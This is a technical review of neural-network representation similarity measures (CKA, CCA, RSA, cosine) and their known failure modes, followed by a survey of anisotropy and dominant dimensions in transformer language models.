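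The theory constrains geometry less than its conclusion suggests. Two ReLU units count as aligned even if one is a multiple of the other, and the multiple can differ from unit to unit. The two networks in the worked example are therefore perfectly aligned, even though nearest neighbours differ between them. Yamins and Nayebi show that raw RSA and CKA scores can differ between aligned networks if one contains more copies of some units. In transformers, they find that individual units align inside the feed-forward layers but not in the residual stream, where the theory implies only a linear match between networks.

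Robustness to weight noise fixes all cosines in a linear network but leaves the individual units free to rotate. Contravariance fixes the units only up to scale, so the cosines can still vary. Both results require a condition beyond the network's function, and whether large trained networks meet these conditions is still unknown.

The version of contravariance for approximate matches also weakens with depth, because each layer multiplies the squared error by the square of a constant. If that constant were 1.2, ten layers would multiply the squared error by about 38.

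### From possible networks to trained ones

The existence proofs show that a network's outputs do not determine its cosines. The cosines of a particular trained network are arbitrary only if training could just as well have produced one of the alternatives. This is true of Steck's first objective, where all rescaled solutions have exactly the same loss. Hidden layers are different because of weight decay and random initial weights. Gradient descent also behaves the same way on rotated versions of a network but not on stretched ones, which is part of Kornblith and colleagues' case against measures that are invariant to every invertible map. Training therefore selects a scale for each direction, partly for reasons of optimisation that have little to do with the task.

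Separately trained networks also differ by more than the exact symmetries. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another, allowing only a reordering and positive rescaling of the units in between. Accuracy fell by less than about 10 percentage points at most layers. An unrestricted linear map preserved more accuracy, so the two networks' units were not just reordered and rescaled copies of each other.

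Sweeney found a sharper contrast in language models. Models fine-tuned from the same base kept between 96.2% and 100% of their coordinates in place. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, which were trained separately, the best reordering of coordinates with sign flips predicted new activations worse than a constant would have. Across the pairs of separately trained models tested, only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates corresponded reliably.

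Ordinary training can also produce the kind of rearrangement that Nielsen and colleagues constructed. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier repeatedly with a two-dimensional final layer. In one run, the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. However, their predictions also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, and two dimensions leave unusually little room for ten classes. In separate experiments on artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar predictions and final activations. This suggests that such rearrangements may be less common in large networks than in the small ones where they are easiest to see.

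## Mathematical results and altered networks: what kernel alignment responds to

Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA for neural networks in 2019 partly because CCA gives all full-rank representations the same score once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. At that width, an invertible matrix can turn any such representation into any other. A convolutional layer with 64 channels at 32 × 32 positions has 65,536 units, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so CCA could not distinguish its activations from random numbers even with the whole training set.

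Their other argument is that CCA ignores the variance of a layer's principal components, which are weighted combinations of the layer's units. The first component has the largest possible variance, and each later one has the largest variance that remains. Networks trained from different starting weights had similar high-variance components, but CCA gives two networks that agree only in those components the same score as two that agree only in low-variance ones.

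To compare the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 ten times, starting from different random weights each time. For each layer of one trained network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the one at the same depth. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Measure | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
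| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 × median distance | 80.6% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 × median distance | 99.3% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

This result did a lot to make linear CKA the default. But the test only requires the right layer to score higher than the others, so it shows little about what a score of 0.8 means. Linear CKA's advantage also shrank in transformers, where every measure did better than chance and squared CCA was among the best.

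### How variance weights the score

Let $u_i$ be the $i$-th principal component of $X$, written as a unit vector with one entry per input, and let $\lambda_i$ be proportional to its variance. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for $Y$. Linear CKA is then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

The score sums the squared match between each component of $X$ and each component of $Y$, weighted by the product of their eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$. Mean squared CCA is the same sum without the weights, divided by the number of components.

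Suppose two representations each have one component with eigenvalue 100 and 99 components with eigenvalue 1. They share the large component, and all the small ones are unrelated. The numerator of CKA is $100\times100 = 10{,}000$ and the denominator is $100^2 + 99 = 10{,}099$, so CKA is 0.99. Yet the shared component accounts for only about half of the variance (100 out of 199). If they instead share the 99 small components and the large ones are unrelated, the numerator is 99 and CKA is 0.01.

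| | Only the large component shared | Only the 99 small components shared |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in common | 50% | 50% |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Mean squared CCA | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, rescaled (0 to 2) | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Procrustes distance is nearly the same in the two cases because it weights a shared component by its eigenvalue, whereas CKA weights it by the eigenvalue squared. If the next layer's weights act only on the small components, the pair with a CKA of 0.99 shares nothing that the next layer uses.

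In trained classifiers, large components often matter for the task. Kornblith and colleagues found that two CIFAR-10 networks agreed mainly in their largest components. In the last hidden layer, which has 64 units, they agreed on about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. This favours weighting components by variance. However, Ding and colleagues found that deleting small components can reduce what a classifier recovers from a layer while barely changing CKA.

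The weighting can also change which models look most alike. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) compares language and vision models on captioned scenes and reports that linear CKA and neighbourhood measures rank the small language model BLOOM-560M differently.

### Alterations that leave the output unchanged

Since variance controls the score, changing a layer's variances can change CKA even if the layer's output stays the same. To separate the scores of aligned networks, for example, Yamins and Nayebi replace one ReLU unit with $M$ identical copies and divide its outgoing weights equally among them. The next layer receives exactly the same input, but the copied unit now counts $M$ times in every dot product between activations.

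If one unit in a layer of 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance is copied so that it appears ten times, the CKA between the original layer and the new one is 0.77. If it appears a thousand times, the CKA is 0.11.

Yamins and Nayebi propose two fixes. The first counts each distinct unit once, scaled to length 1, which discards all differences in importance between units. The second weights each unit by the strength of its outgoing weights relative to the resources needed to produce its activation, so the score includes some information about later layers.

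Noise has a similar effect. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to train networks to solve a task in unfamiliar ways by penalising similarity to a reference network. They noticed that a network could avoid most such penalties without finding a new solution. Suppose the reference activations contain $k$ task variables, and a second network contains the same variables, rotated, plus many units carrying strong random noise that no later weight uses. With $P$ inputs, the linear CKA between the two networks is at most about $\sqrt{k/P}$, which is 0.03 for ten variables and 10,000 inputs.

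The score falls because strong noise makes all inputs about equally dissimilar, so the second network's kernel matrix approaches a multiple of the identity matrix. Such a matrix has little overlap with a kernel matrix built from ten variables.

Qian and Pehlevan state that RSA also shrinks toward zero. This is wrong for the version they analyse, which takes the cosine between two lists of squared distances. When all distances in the noisy network are equal, that cosine is the mean of the reference network's squared distances divided by their root mean square. For ten independent Gaussian variables, it is about 0.91. The claim holds for the usual RSA, which correlates the lists and so subtracts their means first.

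The result of linear regression depends on the direction of prediction. The reference activations explain only a share $k/P$ of the variance in the noisy network, but the noisy network predicts the reference perfectly. Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalised the second direction. They note that CCA would also have ruled out such a network, so the invariance that makes it useless on very wide layers is an advantage here.

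### Moving some of the points

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed what happens when part of a dataset shifts. They start with a centred representation $X$ and make a copy in which a subset $S$ of the inputs stays in place, while all other activations move a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

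$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\cdot\;\frac{\lVert \bar x_S\rVert^2}{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

- **Size of the subset.** $\rho$ is the share of inputs in $S$. If half of the inputs stay in place, the first factor is 1. If 1% do, it is about 0.01.
- **Position of the subset.** $\bar x_S$ is the mean activation of $S$. The second factor compares its squared length with the average squared length of all activations. It is large if the two groups were already far apart, since the original then contains some of the structure that the shift exaggerates.
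- **Effective dimension.** $D$ is the participation ratio, which equals the number of components if they all have the same variance and 1 if a single component has all of it. The 100-component representation above has a participation ratio of only 3.9.

The limit follows from CKA's weighting of components by their eigenvalues. A large enough shift gives the copy one dominant component, which only separates the inputs that moved from those that did not. CKA then measures how strongly the original separated the same two groups.

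Moving a single input is the extreme case. Because CKA centres the data, moving one activation to the right has the same effect as moving all the others to the left, so the moved point can take the role of $S$. Let it be one of 10,000 inputs, with typical length and a participation ratio of 25. The limit is

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times 1\times\sqrt{25} \approx 0.0005,$$

although 9,999 of the 10,000 activations are identical in the two representations.

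The point has to move a long way for this to happen. With the same numbers, moving it in a random direction by about 45 times the typical length lowers CKA to 0.7, and only much larger shifts bring it near zero. The longest unnormalised activation that Gupta and colleagues found in GPT-J was close to this size, at 43 times the average length.

Whether such a shift affects the network depends on the next layer. If that layer's weights are all perpendicular to the direction of the shift, the weighted sums it computes do not change. Davari and colleagues also consider a weaker condition, in which the shift keeps two classes on the same sides of a separating plane with the same margin. The same linear classifier then still assigns every input to the right class, though its scores may change.

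### Translated classes and redrawn similarity maps

Davari and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a unit cube in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 from a second cube just beside it, then moved the second cube away in a random direction. CKA quickly fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for this arrangement.

They regard the drop as a failure because each cube kept its internal geometry and the two remained separate. Whether it is a failure depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A typical pair of points in one cube is about 13 units apart, and the cubes' centres were originally only 1.1 units apart. The shift turned what was almost a single cloud into two distant ones, which is a large change in the geometry even if it need not affect any classifier.

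RBF CKA also fell below 0.2 when the bandwidth was the median distance or half of it. It did not change when the bandwidth was 0.2 times the median distance, but this is little evidence of robustness. At that bandwidth, two typical points in the original data have a kernel value of about 0.000004, so the kernel matrix contains almost nothing except each point's similarity to itself.

At the other extreme, a very wide RBF kernel behaves like a linear one. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026) reports that the difference between the RBF and linear CKA scores shrinks in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$, with $\sigma$ in units of the median distance. The near-linear range starts roughly where $\sigma$ equals the largest distance in the data divided by the median distance. At ordinary bandwidths, RBF CKA is less sensitive to single outliers. Kernel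 values lie between 0 and 1, so one distant point can change only its own row and column, and by a limited amount, whereas shifting half the data changes half of the matrix.

Davari and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network's last-hidden-layer activations for 10,000 training images and moved those of one class in a direction that crossed none of the planes separating the classes. CKA between the original and shifted activations dropped toward zero, while a single linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of both sets correctly. Moving the activations of just one image had the same effect, but they had to be moved much farther.

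The standard display of CKA results is a map of the scores between all pairs of layers. In their last experiments, Davari and colleagues retrained whole networks to match a target map they had chosen, while keeping each network's outputs close to those of the original.

| Target for the CKA map | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA (0.8 × median) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
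| First and last layers similar | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 84.3% |

Training could even make the map of kernel alignment between layers resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. Making all layers dissimilar sometimes reduced accuracy more. A small vision transformer dropped from 88.7% to 85.2%, and the convolutional network dropped to 81.7% with an RBF bandwidth of 0.4. In the last hidden layer of the network trained to make all its layers similar, a group of images from one class had moved far from the rest. This is the translation described in the theorem, although nothing in the training specified it.

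These networks prove that accuracy does not determine a CKA map, but not that CKA described them wrongly. Retraining changed the weights throughout the network, so the geometry was different, and the new network may also reach its answers differently, since two networks can be equally accurate and compute different things. The copied units, the unused noise and the shifts perpendicular to the next layer's weights are stronger evidence against CKA, because in those cases the output is identical on every input and CKA can still be close to zero.

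These results show that a low CKA score does not always mean that networks compute different functions, but they don't show how often that inference fails in unaltered networks. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter some of these transformations, and that they do not mean to discredit earlier work with CKA. They advise particular caution with downloaded models whose training is unknown, and suggest using several measures, including Procrustes distance.

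### Dominant inputs in unaltered networks

Ordinary training can give a few inputs the same influence on CKA as Davari's translated points. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied very deep or wide image classifiers in which long runs of consecutive layers have almost identical representations according to linear CKA. These layers form a bright square, called a block, on a CKA map. This similarity suggests that the layers in the block are redundant, but the blocks of two networks that differed only in their random starting weights could be very dissimilar.

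Inside a block, each layer's first principal component accounts for most of its variance, so the CKA between two layers is close to the squared cosine between their first components. Nguyen and colleagues therefore looked at which images produced that component. Most images had small values on it, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger. Those few had blue backgrounds in one training run of a 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another.

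Leaving the 10% most dominant images out of the comparison, without changing the networks, eliminated the block in all three runs examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. The score that appeared to describe all 10,000 test images had depended on at most 1,000 of them, and the same layers were much less alike on the rest.

A small number of images can have this effect if their activations are long enough. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images have activations ten times the typical length, all in about the same direction. Their squared lengths add up to about as much as those of the other 9,900 combined. If the rest of the variance is spread over many components, this matches the earlier example, in which one shared component with half of the variance gave a CKA of 0.99.

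RBF and cosine kernels produced weaker blocks than the linear kernel, but all of them were sensitive to the dominant images. Removing those images eliminated the blocks under every kernel.

The dominant component reflects a real response to background colour rather than noise. When Nguyen and colleagues filled a whole image with the blue of one background, the blue-sensitive network responded even more strongly than it had to the original photograph, while plain white had much less effect. CKA correctly detects that the layers in a block share this strong response, but it does not show that they respond similarly to images in general.

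It is less clear whether the network needs this response. Nguyen and colleagues trained new networks with a penalty on any first component that accounted for more than 20% of a layer's variance. The blocks disappeared, but accuracy did not fall, and it rose slightly on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes. Good accuracy therefore doesn't require a dominant component, but the experiment doesn't show what the component does in a network that has one, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the penalty may have had other effects on training. They also studied only large networks trained on small datasets, and left language models as an open question.

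Many layers can also score as similar because the later ones contribute little to the task. When Kornblith and colleagues made a plain convolutional network eight times deeper, CKA showed that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. They then trained a linear classifier on each layer and found that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The classifiers were needed to establish that the extra layers added nothing useful.

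### Similarity already present in the inputs

Two layers can also have a high CKA because both preserve similarities already in the data. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. CKA between the networks' early layers was high, although their filters looked very different and linear classifiers performed differently on the three sets of activations.

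Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, treat the inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate without any direct link between them. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to get similar activations in the first few layers of any network, even a random one. The remedy is to compute the kernel matrix $K_0$ of the raw inputs and subtract from each layer's kernel matrix $K$ the part that $K_0$ predicts:

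$$\tilde K = K - \hat\alpha K_0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K_0, K\rangle}{\langle K_0, K_0\rangle},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The subtraction can leave negative eigenvalues, which a kernel matrix may not have, so Cui and colleagues remove these, rescale the rest and then compute CKA as usual.

Their first example compares the first layers of two pairs of image classifiers on 20 images. One pair is a pretrained network and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The other is two networks scrambled by adding heavy random noise to every weight. Ordinary CKA was 0.95 for the related pair and 0.99 for the scrambled pair. After the correction, the related pair scored higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.43. A sample this small inflates CKA by itself, so the order of the scores matters more than their exact values.

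In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 pairs of random networks with 50 pairs in which one network was trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the other on CIFAR-10. They counted how many trained pairs scored clearly higher than the random ones. The correction raised this share from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA, averaged over the network's eight blocks of layers. No measure separated trained pairs from random ones in the last four blocks.

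The correction made the most difference in comparisons across several datasets. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and compared each version with the original on text in its own language. They expected more change for languages further from English, which dominated the original training data. Ordinary CKA tended to give the opposite order, with a rank correlation of −0.23 between CKA and the languages' similarity to English. The correction raised this to 0.72. Ordinary CKA scores depended partly on how similar the sentences in each dataset were to one another.

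Correcting CKA helped much less on a single dataset. Cui and colleagues compared 50 CIFAR-10 networks with the most accurate of them and tested whether similar representations went with similar accuracy on corrupted images. The rank correlation was 0.139 with ordinary CKA and 0.145 with the corrected version. They accept that ordinary CKA is adequate for comparing networks on one dataset.

The subtraction also assumes that input similarity combines additively with the network's contribution. This is plausible in early layers but less so in deep ones, where Cui and colleagues suspect the assumption limits the method. The subtraction treats inherited similarity as something the network did not compute, although preserving it may be part of the task. In some neuroscience studies, for example, researchers want to keep the structure of the inputs. For a layer that only rotates its input, $\tilde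 K$ is zero, so there is nothing for the corrected score to compare.

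## Measurements of trained language models: anisotropy and dominant dimensions

In language models, a few coordinates can control the similarity scores for almost every pair of tokens, whereas in the image classifiers that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a few unusual inputs controlled the scores. The first sign of this in language models was high cosine similarity even between unrelated words. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) ran sentences through ELMo, a recurrent network with two layers, and through the twelve-layer transformers BERT and GPT-2. He used 1,000 samples to estimate the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in each layer. The term "anisotropy" usually refers to this average.

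If activations pointed in evenly spread directions, the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words would be near 0. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and rose to almost 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo also tended to be more anisotropic in higher layers, and only ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, had an average close to 0. Ethayarajh concluded that the activations of all words lie in a narrow cone, and suggested that this is inherent to taking context into account, or at least a by-product of it.

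If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are unusually different. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random average from every score. On this adjusted measure, uses of the same word grew less alike in higher layers, and in GPT-2's last layer they were hardly more alike than random words. However, an adjusted score cannot exceed 1 minus the random average. If that average is 0.99, the maximum is 0.01, so every word looks almost completely context-specific however the model represents it.

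### Splitting cosine by dimension

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked which coordinates produce the high average. Cosine is a sum over dimensions, and dimension $i$ contributes $x_iy_i/(\lVert x\rVert\lVert y\rVert)$. For two tokens drawn independently, the expected value of this sum is

$$\mathbb E[\cos(x,y)] = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{x_i}{\lVert x\rVert}\right]\right)^{2}.$$

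Anisotropy is therefore the squared length of the average unit vector. A dimension contributes to it only if the dimension's mean is nonzero after each activation is scaled to unit length.

Timkey and van Schijndel estimated these contributions from 500,000 token pairs, sampled from 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia. They tested GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all transformers with 768 dimensions and 12 layers, along with two older sets of word vectors that ignore context. In XLNet's two most anisotropic layers, 10 and 11, a single dimension contributed 99.0% and 99.6% of the average cosine. In Word2vec, the largest contribution from any single dimension was 3%.

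In XLNet's last layer, the dominant dimension had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. With these values, the dominant dimension adds about 70 times as much to a vector's squared length as the other 767 combined.

Removing the five dimensions that contributed most to the average cosine in each layer brought that average down to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model. Uses of the same word were then clearly more similar to each other than random words were in every layer, including GPT-2's last. The vectors do lie in a cone, but a few of the 768 dimensions account for most of this effect.

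### Large means and large variances

A high average cosine would do little harm if it only added the same amount to every score. Suppose that, without the dominant coordinate, all activations have length 1, one pair of tokens has a cosine of 0.8, and another has a cosine of 0.2. The table shows how adding the dominant coordinate changes these cosines.

| Added coordinate | Pair with 0.8 | Pair with 0.2 |
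|---|---|---|
| 10 for every token | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| 3 or −3: opposite signs in the 0.8 pair, equal signs in the 0.2 pair | −0.82 | 0.92 |

The constant coordinate moves both scores closer to 1 and to each other but keeps their order, while the varying coordinate reverses it. If the varying coordinate is 3 for half of all tokens and −3 for the other half, it adds nothing to the average cosine, so a measurement of anisotropy would not detect it.

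To find out which case applied, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dimensions that contributed most to the average cosine and recomputed the cosines of the same pairs. They reported $r^2$, the share of variance in the original cosines that the new ones explain.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top dimension | $r^2$ without one dimension | $r^2$ without three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
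| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.64 | 28% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.37 | 69% | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.88 | 97% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Word2vec | 0.13 | 3% | 0.998 | 0.993 |

In BERT's layer 11 and XLNet's layer 12, one dimension almost entirely determines which pairs look similar. In GPT-2's last layer, the top dimension supplies 76% of the average cosine, but removing it leaves most of the variation between pairs, so it is closer to the constant coordinate in the example. The other two dominant dimensions must vary more, because removing all three lowers $r^2$ to 0.232.

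Subtracting each dimension's mean doesn't change Euclidean distance, so the layers where a few dimensions dominate it differ from those where a few dominate cosine similarity. In BERT's last layer, Euclidean distances before and after removing the dimension with the most variance had an $r^2$ of 0.990. In GPT-2's layer 9, removing the three dimensions with the most variance gave an $r^2$ of only 0.002, compared with 0.490 for cosine similarity after removing the three dimensions that contribute most to it.

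In the published tables, the cosine and Euclidean figures for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical to three decimals in every layer, so one set is probably a copy of the other, and it isn't clear which. The figures for removing three and five dimensions are also identical in all four transformers. Neither problem affects the BERT result, but XLNet's 0.028 is a little less certain.

### What the dominant dimensions respond to

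These results would be no reason to distrust cosine if dimensions contributed to the model's predictions in the same proportions as they contribute to cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one dimension at a time to zero in each of the last four layers. They measured the resulting change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, averaged over 10,000 predictions.

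In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity changed the models' predictions very little. BERT showed a smaller mismatch between a dimension's share of the cosine and its effect on predictions. Across the models, zeroing a dominant dimension often changed predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, but far less than its share of the cosine would suggest.

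A coordinate averaging 180 can have no effect on XLNet's predictions if its unembedding weights are nearly the same for all tokens, because the softmax ignores anything added equally to every token's score. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a dimension's gain and bias in LayerNorm, which are applied after the division by the standard deviation. Their experiment therefore did not test whether a large coordinate affects predictions at the division step, where it could matter by making all the other coordinates smaller.

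The dominant dimensions vary mainly with position and punctuation. In all four models, they took distinctive values at the first token of the input, at full stops, or at both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between two first tokens was above 0.99, whatever the words were. For tokens in other positions, the average was 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa. Researchers now call the most extreme values at such tokens "massive activations".

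Two tokens in these layers may therefore have a high cosine because neither is a full stop. This is a real property of the activations, but it isn't what someone comparing word meanings wants to measure.

### Agreement with human ratings

Earlier researchers had found that word similarities computed from the last layers of these models match human ratings poorly, and had concluded that late layers lose word meaning as they specialise in prediction. Timkey and van Schijndel checked whether the dominant dimensions could explain the poor match. They used four datasets of human similarity ratings, covering 4,577 word pairs. The ratings are for words without context, so they averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. They then compared the raw cosines with four corrections.

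- **Standardisation** gave the most consistent gains. It improved agreement with the ratings in every layer except some early ones in BERT.
- **Subtracting the mean** helped in most places but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The dominant dimensions there have very large variances, which centring leaves in place.
- **Removing the mean and the top seven principal components** usually worked, but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. For RoBERTa, removing only one component worked better. For GPT-2, no number did.
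- **Spearman correlation** improved every layer of every model, though often by less than standardisation.

After standardisation, the late layers matched human judgments about as well as the middle layers, and sometimes better. The late layers had contained information about word meaning all along, and the apparent decline came from the similarity measure. However, the result applies to words averaged over hundreds of contexts, and it doesn't show that the network uses this information. Standardisation gives every dimension the same variance, but nothing requires later layers to do the same.

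### Isotropy as even variance

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) argue in *IsoScore* that the average cosine does not measure isotropy. In statistics, a distribution is isotropic if it has the same variance in every direction, whatever its mean. For example, if 768 independent coordinates each have mean 10 and standard deviation 1, the variance is the same in every direction, but the average cosine is about 0.99. Subtracting the mean lowers the average cosine to about 0 without changing the variance. GPT-2's activations do have a large nonzero mean, with coordinates ranging from −32 to 198.

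Rudman and colleagues propose a score based only on the variances of the principal components. The published algorithm has seven steps, but the algebra reduces to the participation ratio $D$ from Davari and colleagues' theorem, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{D-1}{d-1}.$$

The score is 1 when all directions have equal variance and 0 when one direction has all of it. It was below 0.18 in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, which corresponds to using fewer than about 139 of 768 dimensions. For GPT and GPT-2, it was so low that the variance was confined to roughly a single direction.

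On this measure, the spread did not shrink significantly in deeper layers, although it had seemed to when measured by average cosine. Rudman and colleagues also point out that uneven variance does not imply a narrow cone. For example, points scattered along a line through the origin are as anisotropic as possible, but half of them point in the opposite direction to the other half.

Their average cosines, from 250,000 pairs, were also much lower than earlier ones. They suspect sampling noise in studies that used as few as 1,000 pairs, but this is unlikely to be the main reason. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the standard error for 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. Differences in the texts or in the tokens sampled are more likely causes.

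IsoScore is better than average cosine at measuring how evenly a layer's activations spread across their space, but it ignores the offset that inflates raw cosines. Because rotating the space doesn't change IsoScore, it also can't show whether the dominant direction is a single coordinate or a mixture of hundreds.

### Whether self-attention makes anisotropy unavoidable

Researchers used to usually attribute anisotropy to rare words. A language model has to give rare and unused tokens low probabilities in almost every context, which can push all activations in the same direction, away from the origin. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested this explanation on models that rare tokens should affect less.

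They first measured models that process characters or bytes, where rare tokens are much less of a problem. All were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that also predict characters or bytes seemed more anisotropic. Speech transformers had an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Among vision transformers, MiT was close to isotropic and ViT had a low average cosine in every layer. Most convolutional networks were isotropic.

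Godey and colleagues then found that the output vectors of an untrained transformer block had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than its input vectors. When they added a common offset to the inputs, attention became sharper, meaning each token concentrated on fewer others. Across BERT's training checkpoints, the average query and the average key in most attention heads moved in the same direction or in opposite directions. Either movement makes the dot products between queries and keys larger in absolute value, which allows sharper attention. The researchers propose that training favours sharp attention and that anisotropy accompanies it.

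In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) report isotropic embedding spaces in the larger models of Pythia, a family of open language models released with their training checkpoints. They trace this to the final LayerNorm, which training optimises for isotropy, and argue that earlier theories don't describe how anisotropy develops.

One set of isotropic transformers is enough to refute the claim that every transformer must be anisotropic, but not the weaker claim that sharp attention encourages anisotropy. MiT was already evidence against the stronger claim. If the final LayerNorm produces the isotropy in Pythia, the layers before it may still be anisotropic. Godey and colleagues also say they have shown a correlation, and have not proved that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

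Attention isn't necessary for anisotropy either. ELMo has no self-attention, and neither does Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), Mamba's final states for ten sentences on unrelated subjects had an average cosine of 0.9999. When each sentence was represented by the average of its token outputs instead, the figure was only 0.45. How anisotropic a model appears therefore depends on which of its vectors are compared.

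Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, followed token embeddings across training checkpoints and found that frequent tokens moved less than rare ones. The correlation between log frequency and movement was about −0.5 in Pythia and SmolLM2, but much weaker in EuroBERT, which was trained on data balanced across languages. They also found that the main directions of a model's activations received an unusually large share of the training gradient, so training tends to strengthen directions that are already prominent.

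In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked effective rank, another estimate of how many directions a layer uses, during the training of OLMo and Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. It went through three phases rather than rising or falling throughout, starting with a rapid collapse. Together, these results favour several contributing causes of anisotropy over a single one built into attention.

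### Newer open-weight models

Most of the measurements above are from models with around a hundred million parameters. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports measurements of 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and SmolLM3 from 2025. Using text in ten languages, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity of 5,000 random pairs in each layer. They also counted the principal components needed to cover 98% of the variance.

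The average cosine was also high in these models. It exceeded 0.85 at mid-depth in all of them, although in XGLM-4.5B it also dipped to 0.57 in the middle of the network. Only some of the models showed the same concentration of variance.

| Model | Dimensions | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 |
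| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,702 |

The procedure always keeps at least two components, so one might have been enough in the first three models. Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B have the same average cosine, but their variance is distributed very differently. OPT is close to Rudman's case of a cloud of points that is far from the origin but spread evenly in all directions. Centring should therefore improve cosine as a similarity measure much more in OPT than in Qwen3.

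The 98% of the variance in two components may also come from only a few tokens, similar to the dominant images in Nguyen and colleagues' classifiers. If one token in 40 had an activation vector 50 times as long as the others, always in the same direction, that direction would account for about 98% of the variance.

GPT-2's rise in average cosine toward the last layer did not appear in four of the five model families, where the average rose quickly after the input, stayed high and then dropped sharply in the last two layers. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports another pattern in Llama models, where average cosine jumps in the second layer, stays stable through the middle layers and rises again near the end. Conclusions about GPT-2's late layers therefore can't be applied to newer models without measuring those models.

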